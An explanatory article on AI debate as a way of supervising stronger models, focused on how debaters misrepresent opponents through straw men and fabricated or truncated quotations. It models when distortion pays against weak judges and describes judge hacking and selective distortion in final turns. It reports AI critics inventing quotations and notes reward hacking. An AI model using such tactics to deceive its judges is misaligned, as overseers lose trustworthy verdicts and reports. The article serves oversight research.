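# Misrepresenting the Opponent in AI Debate

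## How AI debate works and what counts as misrepresenting an opponent

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems with more knowledge than whoever is checking them. Two systems argue against each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker language model, decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or as a reward in training the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method, and later experiments have kept much of its design.

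A debater wins by persuading the judge, and one way to do that is to misrepresent the opponent. This means attributing to them a claim that differs from what they said, in a way that matters to the verdict.

### Why a judge might want two experts

Someone who cannot do a backflip can still see whether a simulated robot has done one. Much AI training relies on this kind of judgment. People rate outputs they could not have produced, and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. Irving and colleagues were concerned with tasks where rating also fails, because the answer has a flaw that the judge would never find unaided. A second expert can point out the flaw, but the judge may be unable to tell whether the criticism is correct. The expert who gave the answer therefore needs a chance to reply, and the second expert needs a chance to respond to that reply.

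The proposal for AI debate uses a choice of holiday as an example. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first reply would have chosen Bali without knowing about the passport, and a judge who stopped one step later would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the expedited service. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary of the proposal, compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

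The debaters in this example follow a single line of argument and leave out everything else, such as Bali's nicer beaches. This keeps the debate short enough for a person to follow, but it only works if each debater answers what the other actually said. If Bob had rebutted the claim that Americans may not enter Bali, the judge would have ruled on something Alice never argued.

### One debate, turn by turn

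In the original game, both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one debater is an equal loss for the other.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, in place of future AI systems. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge first read the question and two possible answers, and wrote down how likely each seemed. The debaters were randomly assigned opposing answers, so one of them always had to argue for a false one. They wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. The judge then commented, debater A spoke and debater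 B spoke, and this cycle repeated until the judge ended the debate. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, and up to 250 of those could be exact quotations from the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. One round could reveal about 1.8% of an average story.

The judge's final probabilities are the verdict, and each debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to that debater's answer. If the judge stops at 80% for A's answer, A scores log₂ 0.8, or about −0.32, and B scores log₂ 0.2, about −2.32. The judge's own score is the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every time the judge chose to continue. The debaters' formula doesn't depend on how they moved the judge, so a debater who moved the judge from 50% to 80% by twisting the opponent's words scores the same −0.32 as one who did it with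 evidence.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate for a fixed three rounds, with 150 words per argument. In each round both debaters write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, so neither can reply to a distortion the other makes in the third round.

Researchers also differ on whether to assign debaters their answers. Doing so ensures that a debater defends a wrong answer in every debate, which is convenient for an experiment, but an AI system in use might well argue for whatever it thinks is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer the same model would give if asked directly, and the other opposes it.

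### Consultancy, and debates with a critic

Researchers measure what the second expert contributes by comparing debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge would get as much text per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model seeks approval and nobody contradicts it. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

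In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a difference in the same direction. Their debaters were AIs, there was no hidden story, and the topics were scientific and technological ones that few laypeople know. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

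A consultant argues alone, so it has no opponent to misrepresent. It can distort the story or dodge the judge's question, but the judge knows what the question was. Adding a second expert gives the judge someone who can object, but it also lets each expert misrepresent what the other said.

In the generator-critic form of debate, one model proposes a solution and the other argues against it without defending a rival answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to play both parts on mathematics problems. In some runs, the generator may add a rebuttal to the critique. A weaker model then judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes go to the generator, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a similar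 format, in which the judge sees the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's argument.

A debater defending its own answer can win by arguing well for it and barely mentioning the other side, but a critic has to describe someone else's work and say what is wrong with it. Without a rebuttal turn, no one can reply to that description. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened the judge in that setting, the critic began bluffing, and routinely made up direct quotations instead of criticising the actual mathematics.

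### Distorting the source and distorting the opponent

In an invented case, two debaters disagree about whether a trial showed that a drug lowers blood pressure in patients over 60. Debater A, who says it did, tells the judge, "The drug lowered blood pressure in patients over 60; in younger patients the trial found no effect." Debater B has to persuade the judge otherwise. The judge has not read the trial report and cannot get it.

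B can misrepresent either the source text or what A said. If B falsely says that the report records no change in older patients, the judge cannot look this up and must depend on A to object and on whatever exact quotations the rules allow. If B falsely says that A has conceded the drug is useless, the judge can check A's sentence a few lines up in the transcript. The same words, such as "The trial found no effect", can be a claim about the source or about the opponent, depending on whether B attributes them to the report or to A.

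Representing A faithfully is also separate from being right about the drug. Suppose A misread the report and younger patients improved as well. B should say so, but still has to report A's claim as A made it. Both the dishonest debater, who has the wrong answer to defend, and the honest one might misrepresent an opponent. An honest debater in a hurry to win can caricature a bad argument that would have lost anyway.

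Distortion of the opponent seems easier to catch. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, point out that it works only if the audience doesn't notice, and that the audience can notice only if it knows the correct version. A debate judge has the original statements to hand, as newspaper readers rarely do, and under Khan and colleagues' limits the entire transcript is at most 900 words. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, notes that in accounts of the fallacy the target is usually a third party looking on, since it is hard to persuade people that they said something they didn't. In AI debate that third party is the judge, and the misrepresented debater, who knows better, has every reason to speak up.

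This advantage shrinks as the transcript grows. *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments* (Walton and Macagno, 2019) separates easy textbook cases, a couple of sentences each, from hard ones that require interpreting a long stretch of text before saying whether a distortion took place. A straw man also distorts what someone else said, so a judge who is thinking about the drug has to stop and check the wording instead. *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński) draws on earlier work by Sally Jackson, who argued that people stop examining a claim once it takes more effort than the issue seems to be worth.

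Technical language makes misrepresentation harder to catch, because a judge may find the original sentence and still not see that it was distorted. Suppose A wrote that the difference in younger patients "did not reach statistical significance", and B reported this as "A agrees that the drug does nothing for younger patients". A lay judge could compare the two sentences and see no discrepancy, but failing to detect an effect is different from showing that none exists. So the judge's lack of expertise, which is the reason for holding a debate, can make this check fail even though it requires no access to the source.

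### The kinds of distortion

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey divide straw-man arguments into three forms, and *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) gives an example of each. The ordinary straw man distorts what the opponent said into a weaker version in order to refute it. In their example, one speaker proposes amending a professional association's system of job interviews, and the other replies that abandoning the system altogether would be undesirable. B can do the same to A by saying, "A says this drug lowers blood pressure. It did nothing for younger patients, so A is wrong." B drops A's age limit, then refutes the broader claim with the second half of A's own sentence.

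A weak man is possible only when the opponent has made more than one argument. Suppose A has also mentioned that several older patients reported feeling better. B tells the judge, "A's evidence is that patients felt better. That is not a blood pressure reading." A did say that patients felt better, and B's objection is sound, but B treats A's weakest argument as the whole case. Comparing B's words with A's will not expose this, so the judge has to notice what B left out. Attacking a weak argument is harmless if B admits that stronger ones remain.

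With a hollow man, B invents a position that nobody in the debate has taken, such as "People on A's side think a drug needs no trial so long as doctors like it." *Don't Feed The Trolls* treats the phrase "some say" as the usual giveaway, since such a vague attribution protects the speaker from a charge of lying. That vagueness ought to look suspicious in a debate with only one opponent, whose every word is on record.

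Quotation marks add to the danger because readers expect the words inside them to be exact. Walton and Macagno (2009), in *Wrenching from Context*, contrast the straw man, which typically works by paraphrase, with quotation out of context, which can leave every quoted word intact. B could write, "A admits that 'the trial found no effect'." B has accurately copied five consecutive words of A's but cut the phrase immediately before them, "in younger patients", which limited the claim. The result contradicts what A said about the patients the question concerns.

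Walton and Macagno discuss a real case that closely matches this one. During the 1996 American election campaign, a Republican press aide quoted Al Gore as saying "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer". Gore had said those words on television in 1992, but he was describing what some tobacco company scientists would claim, and he went on to say that smoking does cause lung cancer. Every quotation leaves something out, but the omission becomes a fault when the missing words change what the speaker was claiming.

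A fabricated quotation contains words that the opponent never used. B might write, "In A's own words, 'the drug failed in older patients.'" Searching the transcript would expose this quotation but not the truncated one, because the truncated one uses only words that A wrote. Smaller alterations can do the same damage. Galileo wrote in a letter that some words in Scripture, taken literally, appear to differ from the truth. When Father Niccolò Lorini copied the letter to use against Galileo, he changed this to say that the words are false.

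An iron man, by contrast, distorts somebody's position by making it more defensible than it was. Attributing to A the bolder claim that the drug works for everybody would still make a straw man, because that claim is much easier to refute than A's. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes a politician who denied that Ronald Reagan ever raised taxes. A sympathetic blogger defended a different claim, that taxes were lower overall by the end of Reagan's time in office, which made the interviewer who had corrected the politician seem to have her facts wrong.

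A debater could also misrepresent its own earlier claim. Suppose A first says only that "the drug lowers blood pressure", then limits the claim to older patients after B objects. If A insists it meant older patients all along, B's accurate criticism starts to look like a straw man. The judge has to check the transcript to see which debater is misrepresenting the other.

### When a paraphrase is fair

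Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed, treats arguing as a joint attempt to settle a disagreement on its merits. Its standpoint rule forbids attacks on a standpoint that the other party has not put forward. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, explains that such attacks leave the two sides talking at cross-purposes and their original disagreement unresolved. B's straw man, hollow man and both doctored quotations break this rule. The weak man arguably complies with the rule's wording, since A did make the feeble argument.

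The rule allows paraphrase. In Younis's account, a faithful restatement attributes to speakers the commitments they have in fact taken on, meaning roughly those they cannot take back without contradicting themselves. Oswald and Lewiński argue that even an uncharitable reading is legitimate if it is plausible in context, and that some contexts call for more precision than others. Walton, in *The straw man fallacy*, likewise judges a speaker's commitments by the type of conversation the speaker was supposed to be having.

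This test allows B to be hostile. "By A's own account the trial found nothing in younger patients, so A's whole case rests on one age group" is unflattering but fair, because A is committed to both claims. "A concedes that the drug doesn't work in general" is harder to classify. In casual conversation, someone who says a drug did nothing for one age group has more or less granted that. But this debate is only about what one trial showed for patients over 60, and "in general" could lead the judge to think the drug failed for them too.

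## When distorting the opponent helps a debater win

A slanted paraphrase helps B only if the judge believes it, or notices the slant and doesn't mind. The original argument for debate gives a reason to expect both to be rare. Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every state where neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy. They treat this as a claim to test in each new setting.

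### From the lie to the penalty

Their example of how debate can expose a lie is about counting primes. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some very large number. She must defend her total by giving a count for each half of the range, and if the total is false, at least one of those counts is false too. Bob says which one, Alice splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

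Debaters don't need to narrow down a lie about the opponent in this way. If B invents a concession, A can point to the sentence that disproves it. A also avoids a known problem with debate, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find.

But A's correction achieves nothing unless the judge accepts it and then holds it against B. When B lies about the drug, accepting the correction already weakens B's case. If B claims that the trial found no improvement in older patients and A shows that it did, B loses the main evidence for B's answer. But if A shows only that A never made the concession, the judge returns to the view they held before B spoke, having learned almost nothing about the drug. Michael and colleagues' scoring even discouraged judges from penalising B, because judges lost points for marking down a debater with the right answer.

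*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the hope that judges can falsify local claims as a proxy for falsifying global ones. A judge can easily check the local claim that B reported A correctly, but the result is a poor proxy for whether the drug works. A misreport may be weak evidence against B's case, since a debater with a good case has less need to cheat.

Irving and colleagues therefore suggest instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has revealed it, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. They don't say how heavy the punishment should be, and they don't call for an automatic loss. They also suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". Under that instruction, a false report of A's words would count directly against B. An experiment that asks the judge only which answer is correct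 lacks this protection.

B can still try to persuade the judge that the misquotation doesn't matter. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reported on debates between people that OpenAI ran to test the method. A reader commenting on the write-up predicted that a debater cornered on one point would start arguing that the point was irrelevant. After a misquotation, that defence is often partly true. B can say, "Fine, A didn't concede it, but the question is whether the drug works", and move on.

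### How often the judge has to catch it

A simple payoff model puts noticing and caring together. It is an illustration devised here, with invented numbers, and doesn't come from any experiment.

Suppose B wins with probability w0 after replying to A faithfully. If B distorts A's words and the judge misses it, B wins with probability wu. If the judge catches it, B wins with probability wc. The judge catches a distortion with probability d, so distorting wins with probability (1 − d) × wu + d × wc. That beats a faithful reply when

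d < (wu − w0) / (wu − wc)

If a faithful reply wins 40% of the time, an undetected distortion 60% and a detected one 10%, B does better by distorting when the judge catches fewer than 40% of distortions (0.20/0.50). B wins 45% of the time by distorting if the judge catches 30% of distortions, but only 35% if the judge catches half. The model therefore predicts more distortion as judges get weaker. This fits what Kenton and colleagues saw when they weakened their judge and the critic began inventing quotations.

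The judge's penalty for distortion determines wc, B's chance of winning when caught. If the judge doesn't penalize a detected distortion, so that B still wins 40% of the time, the threshold is 1, and distortion helps B unless the judge catches every case. If B always loses when caught, the threshold falls to one third. A substantial penalty provides most of the deterrent even when it leaves B some chance of winning, since reducing that chance from 10% to zero lowers the threshold only from 0.40 to 0.33.

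A debater who is already losing risks little by distorting the opponent's argument. If B would win only 10% of the time with a faithful reply, and 10% of the time after getting caught, B may as well try the distortion. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight because only winning or losing counts. They suggest that the judge could instead give a debater any score between −1 and 1, and the opponent the negative of that score, so that a debater who is behind could still end up with a worse result.

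### False complaints

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and treat a fair paraphrase as a distortion. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling debate judges with signal detection theory, which distinguishes missing something that is there from raising a false alarm.

Suppose the judge mistakes 10% of faithful replies for distortions, and B's chance of winning in those cases drops to 10%, the same as when B is caught distorting. A faithful reply then wins 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 37% of the time. This raises the threshold, the share of distortions the judge must catch to deter them, from 0.40 to 0.46.

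A heavier penalty can deter distortion, but it also makes false complaints more valuable. If A persuades the judge that B's fair paraphrase was a straw man, B's chance of winning falls from 40% to 10%, and A's rises by 30 percentage points because the game is zero-sum. If the penalty is certain defeat, A gains 40 points. A then has more reason to complain and to get better at it. If the judge comes to condemn 19% of faithful replies instead of 10%, the threshold returns to 0.46, which cancels the benefit of the heavier penalty.

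| B's chance of winning once the judge finds a distortion | Faithful replies wrongly condemned | Detection rate needed to deter distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0.40 |
| 0% | none | 0.33 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.46 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.40 |
| 0% | 19% | 0.46 |

Readers of the 2020 write-up spotted the same problem in a rule it proposed for catching inconsistent debaters. Under that rule, a team could win outright by guessing which of two definitions came from the opponent's teammate. One reader pointed out that a team expecting to lose should call for this test immediately, because even a blind guess wins half the time.

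Penalizing failed complaints would help. In the model's first case, a false complaint succeeds 10% of the time and gains A 3 percentage points on average. If A loses 4 points for each failure, complaining falsely loses slightly more than it gains. Genuine complaints remain worthwhile as long as the judge accepts more than about 7% of them. But the penalty works only if false complaints rarely succeed, and in a technical debate a lay judge might accept many more of them.

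*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports rates of fabricated objections by critics between 0.8% and 1.7% on a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, and between 3.0% and 10.7% on programming problems. Those objections were about proposed solutions, not misquotation, so the rates can't be used for the model's numbers. But they suggest that how often critics make unfounded charges depends heavily on the task.

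### The debater with the right answer

The formula applies to both debaters, including the one defending the right answer. Suppose the honest debater wins 70% of the time with faithful replies, 85% with an undetected distortion and 40% with a detected one. Against a judge who catches one distortion in five, the honest debater wins 76% of the time by distorting. The judge's accuracy rises six percentage points because the honest debater misrepresented the other side. An experimenter who looked only at the verdicts would think the debates had improved. If both debaters distort and the effects cancel out, accuracy might not change.

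Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether manipulative rhetoric helps both sides. They had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions, then rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, heavier on jargon, fallacious, or arranged so that early information would dominate. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in half of these debates and an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the manipulation moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

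This is only indirect evidence about straw men, because they were one of seven fallacies in the fallacious version. That version produced a shift of 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0, so it may have had no effect. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never objected to the new fallacies. The experiment shows what rhetoric can do when nobody exposes it, but it doesn't test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

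Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue more generally that debaters have a lot of freedom even when verdicts are correct. Several different arguments may win the same debate, so a debater can choose among them for some other purpose. In the mathematical form of debate they analyze, one side reports a probability for each step of a long computation. The other side can challenge a report, and the verifier rejects it only if it is off by more than a fixed tolerance. A debater can therefore shift every report slightly and still win. Each shift can reveal a little about a hidden fact unrelated to the question, and the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

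Small distortions of an opponent's argument could build up over a debate. B might report A's "in patients over 60" as "in some patients", then as "in a few patients". A judge might forgive each change and still finish with a poor idea of what A was arguing. Holland and colleagues describe a similar buildup with debaters who leak information rather than misquote anyone, and they propose checking for discrepancies that persist across several rounds. A judge could likewise keep a running count of small distortions.

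How a debater wins matters even when the verdict is right, because training rewards everything the winner did, including the misquotation. It also matters to anyone who reads the transcript to find out why one answer is better than the other.

### Reading time and the last word

The judge may notice a distortion unaided or may need the opponent to point it out. Suppose debater B distorts A's words, and the judge notices 15% of such distortions unaided and accepts half of A's complaints about the rest. The detection rate is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 0.58, which is above the 0.40 needed to make distortion a bad bet in the first version of the model. If B distorts A's words in the last speech of the debate, A can't complain, so the rate falls to 0.15 and the distortion becomes a good bet.

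Irving and colleagues suggest testing whether last words matter this much by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings the judge at the end of the debate, they say, the debate method isn't working. Changing the order of turns or adding cross-examination may help A answer.

A judge with little reading time is less likely to notice a distortion unaided. In the OpenAI experiments, Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time with at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide. Suppose B describes A's position ten times and the judge has time to check two of those descriptions, picked at random. If one of the ten is false, the judge has a 20% chance of finding it. If three are false, the judge has a 53% chance of finding at least one, and three are worth the risk only if B wins at least about 74% of the time when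 undetected. A hurried judge therefore deters B from making several false descriptions more than from making one.

If A complains that B has distorted its argument, the judge knows where to look, but the complaint uses up some of A's words. Under a limit of 150 words, a debater who uses 50 to correct a distortion has 100 left to discuss the drug. B may therefore gain from a distortion even when the judge catches it.

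Distortion is also harder to catch in very long debates. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. They argue that such a judge could still be useful in theory, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end. But if B misreports something A said 40 statements earlier, the original is outside the three statements the judge can follow, so someone has to bring it up again before the judge can compare the two.

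### When the judge's mistakes are predictable

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to establish to argue that debate training had made a system safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. One assumption they list is "good human input", meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people actually judge. They leave out questions involving value judgments and expect people to be less systematically biased on the remaining technical ones. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis.

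Their honesty requirement is that when both debaters play their best strategies, no dishonest answer should earn more than an honest one. A debater could meet that requirement by giving the right answer while misquoting the opponent. The form of debate they have in mind leaves less room for this. One side breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities, so the second side has fewer occasions to paraphrase its opponent.

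"Reliably enough" depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats the human judge's answers as varying from one occasion to the next. Asking repeatedly can average out random errors, but not an error the judge makes every time. If ten lay judges all take "did not reach statistical significance" to mean "had no effect", asking all ten won't reveal that B has distorted A's claim.

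A debater who learns where a judge makes mistakes can exploit them, which is known as judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical argument that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement to a smaller question, and the judge rules only on the last one, so an error there can decide the whole debate.

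The judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to safety when a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge is wrong on 5% of possible final questions, and the dishonest debater can steer towards any one of 20. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that the judge gets at least one of the 20 wrong. The honest debater will try to steer elsewhere, so the real risk may be much smaller. Still, Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial for judges to be accurate on the worst claims a debater can reach. Carro and colleagues assigned the claims in their own experiments, so their results measure average performance.

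Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries could reduce the risk, and Irving and colleagues had already proposed taking a majority vote of several judges. Voting helps with distortion only if most jurors would notice it. If each of three jurors independently has a 60% chance of spotting a misquotation, a majority will spot it 65% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, a majority will do so only 22% of the time, less often than a single juror would. At least one of those three will notice it 66% of the time, but that juror then has to convince the others.

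Carro and colleagues measured whether juries reached the correct answer, not whether they noticed distortion. Majority votes of people's individual answers were right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. Discussion among the human judges didn't improve on this. Juries made up of copies of one language model kept the majority's shared error, and going from three jurors to seven didn't help. When three-member juries of this kind discussed the case, a lone juror with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone juror with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Juries made up of different models reversed that pattern, but those models were also given different personas, so either change could explain the result.

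### Whether honesty only has to win on average

Defenders of debate can accept that some distortions will succeed. Training adjusts a model over many debates, so honesty only has to be the better strategy on average. Buhl and colleagues rely on a version of this reply. They want to show that the trained system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, keep training it while it is in use, and restrict it to work where a few mistakes can't do much damage before the next update. Kenton and colleagues provide some experimental support, finding that training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with training a single model on the judge's scores, even though convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the problem.

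The reply is weaker if a debater can tell when the judge is likely to miss a distortion. In the first version of the model, suppose the judge catches 70% of distortions in half of all debates and 20% in the other half. The average is 45%, which is above the threshold. A debater that always distorts wins 37.5% of the time, compared with 40% for one that never does. But a debater that distorts only in the debates with the lower catch rate wins 45% of the time. Training could therefore reward selective distortion even when constant distortion does worse than honesty. Some of the situations where a distortion is likely to be missed are easy for a debater to recognise, such as the final turn.

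The detection rate can also change during training. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They warn that keeping older versions of the debaters as opponents only sometimes prevents this.

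## What experiments with people show about straw men and selective quotation

The payoff model used invented detection rates, but psychologists and linguists have studied real readers. They showed readers an exchange in which one speaker distorts another, then asked what they thought of the speaker or the argument. None of these experiments involved AI debate, so applying the results to debate judges is an inference. The researchers also seldom asked readers whether they had noticed the distortion.

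### Readers with little at stake

Younis summarises one of the first experiments on straw men, published in 2009 by George Bizer, Shirel Kozak and Leigh Ann Holterman. Participants read statements by two fictitious candidates for public office and said which they preferred. One candidate's statement had two versions, one with a straw man and one without. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

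Across the whole sample, the straw man had no effect on preferences. The candidate who used it benefited only when the election was far away. Bizer and colleagues also found that it was more persuasive to people with a high "need for structure", who like to form an opinion quickly. They concluded that straw men work better on people who aren't inclined to process a message carefully.

That is plausible, but distance is an indirect way to vary how carefully people read. Someone thinking about an election where they live might also know more about the issues. The straw man didn't help the candidate with readers who had something at stake, but it didn't hurt the candidate either. In the payoff model, B has no reason to avoid straw men with judges like that.

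Judges in AI debates usually have no personal stake in the question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Michael and colleagues scored judges on accuracy, which gives them a reason to read closely, but nobody knows whether it motivates them as well as caring about the answer would.

### How the wording of a straw man affects readers

Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), in *What makes a straw man acceptable?*, tested whether the wording of a straw man changes how readers receive it. They wrote short dialogues in French between Barbara and Alexandre. In one, Barbara says that young parents need more support because children bring heavy financial responsibilities. Alexandre replies that family allowances should go up. He then adds that parents are under economic pressure in the fair version, or that "it is only about the money" in the straw man.

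In the first of three experiments, readers found a straw man more acceptable when it distorted the other speaker's argument than when it distorted that speaker's overall position. This may be because people can doubt one reason for a conclusion and still accept the conclusion, so the disagreement between the speakers is less obvious. In AI debate, the judge knows which answer each debater is defending, so debater B would have trouble misreporting debater A's answer and would do better to misreport one of A's reasons.

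The second experiment tested the French word "puisque" (roughly "since"), which presents what follows as something the other person has already accepted. Readers found the straw man less acceptable when "puisque" introduced it than when the same words followed in a new sentence. In the third experiment, a straw man was more acceptable when it echoed what the speaker had explicitly said than when it distorted something they had only implied. For example, turning "a lot of financial charges" into "financial ruin" stays closer to Barbara's words than "it is only about the money" does.

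Younis notes that later work by the same researchers also found lower acceptability with "puisque", and that across their studies people agreed less with straw men than with comparable fair messages. In a follow-up, 162 French speakers each read 40 dialogues and answered questions on a six-point scale. Among those who saw versions with "puisque", agreement with Alexandre averaged 3.30 when he used a straw man and 4.30 when he didn't.

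Misrepresentation may not explain all of this gap. "It is only about the money" is a more cynical remark than "parents are under economic pressure", and people might agree with it less even if they had never read what Barbara said. But the same participants rated how proportionate Alexandre's conclusion was to Barbara's statement. They gave the straw men 3.22 and the fair replies 4.07, which is better evidence that they were comparing the two speakers.

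Adding "puisque" ("since") lowered average agreement from 3.92 to 3.68 across straw men and fair replies combined. The word seems to have made readers warier of Alexandre in general. Introducing the argument with "comme", roughly "as", had no such effect. If English-speaking judges react in the same way, "since A admits" could make them trust a debater less even when A really did admit it. A dishonest debater could avoid this loss of trust by leaving out "since".

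Schumann (2022), in *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?*, used the same 40 dialogues to test whether readers notice that a straw man expresses disagreement. One group of 37 French speakers rated how much Alexandre seemed to agree with Barbara, and another group of 38 rated how much he seemed to disagree. Schumann reversed the second group's scores to make the two groups comparable. The wording of the question made no significant difference.

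Readers saw less agreement after a straw man. The average for Barbara's proposal fell from 4.65 out of 6 to 4.42, and the average for her reason fell from 4.65 to 4.04. Even so, they thought Alexandre mostly agreed with her. Schumann suggests that the high scores could reflect the rhetorical skill of whoever uses the straw man. A simpler explanation, at least for the dialogue about parents, is that Alexandre distorts only Barbara's reason and wants to raise family allowances, which is a way of doing what she asked for.

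Debaters in AI debate openly oppose each other, so the judge is unlikely to mistake one for the other's ally. But B could put a distortion in a sentence that sounds cooperative, such as "A and I agree about younger patients, and A accepts that the evidence on older ones is thin." Schumann's results show that readers can see a good deal of agreement in a reply that contains a straw man, though they don't show that this tactic would work.

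### What misrepresentation costs the speaker

Younis ran three experiments to find out whether speakers harm themselves by misrepresenting an opponent. He registered his hypotheses in advance so that he couldn't choose them after seeing the results. He expected misrepresentation to make a speaker seem less trustworthy and less reasonable, and to make the message less persuasive.

Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities should receive a donation. In one type of scenario, one charity had low overheads and the other had higher overheads but did more good for the money. The first speaker gave two arguments for one charity. The second speaker then restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them, or didn't mention them, before giving an argument for the other charity. That final argument was identical in all three versions, and the accurate and inaccurate restatements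 had the same number of words.

Before the main experiments, Younis asked 81 people to rate how accurately the second speaker had represented the first, on a scale from 1 to 7. The misrepresentations averaged 2.54 and the fair restatements 4.88, so people could tell them apart when asked to check. But the fair restatements scored less than a point above 4, which meant "undecided". A debate judge may therefore doubt even an accurate paraphrase of an opponent.

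Each main experiment had a separate group of 200 participants. In the first, participants rated the second speaker on six pairs of words, such as "dishonest" and "honest", or "biased" and "unbiased". In the second, they rated how reasonable the reply was. In the third, they rated how much they agreed with the speakers and how persuasive the speakers were. They also rated which charity they would choose for a $1,000 donation, on a scale from 1 (definitely the first speaker's charity) to 7 (definitely the second speaker's).

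| Average on a seven-point scale | No restatement | Accurate restatement | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 4.72 | 4.76 | 4.37 |
| Reasonableness | 4.75 | 4.82 | 4.08 |
| Agreement and persuasion | 4.12 | 4.29 | 4.15 |
| Choice of charity | 3.57 | 3.68 | 3.69 |

Misrepresenting the opponent lowered trustworthiness by 0.35 points compared with saying nothing about them, and by 0.39 points compared with restating their position accurately. It lowered reasonableness by 0.67 and 0.74 points in the same comparisons. All four differences were statistically significant. The differences in trustworthiness were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and the differences in reasonableness were about half a standard deviation.

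In the third experiment, neither measure of persuasion differed significantly between the three versions. The experiment found neither a benefit to the speaker from misrepresentation nor the loss that Younis had predicted, but small effects in either direction remain possible. Based on the standard error Younis reports, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on the choice of charity, compared with no restatement, runs from about 0.15 points against the speaker who misrepresented the other to about 0.4 points in that speaker's favour.

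Restating the opposing arguments accurately had no significant advantage over not restating them on any measure. Younis had expected it to raise trustworthiness, since it shows that the speaker has understood the other side. He points out that the second speaker restated the opposing arguments but didn't answer them. Earlier research found that mentioning opposing arguments makes a message more credible and persuasive if the message also refutes them, but not otherwise. A debater who restates an argument fairly and then rebuts it might therefore do better than these speakers did.

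The second speaker in Younis's experiment distorted the opposing arguments but never went on to refute the distorted version. If straw men persuade mainly through that refutation, the experiment couldn't have detected most of their effect.

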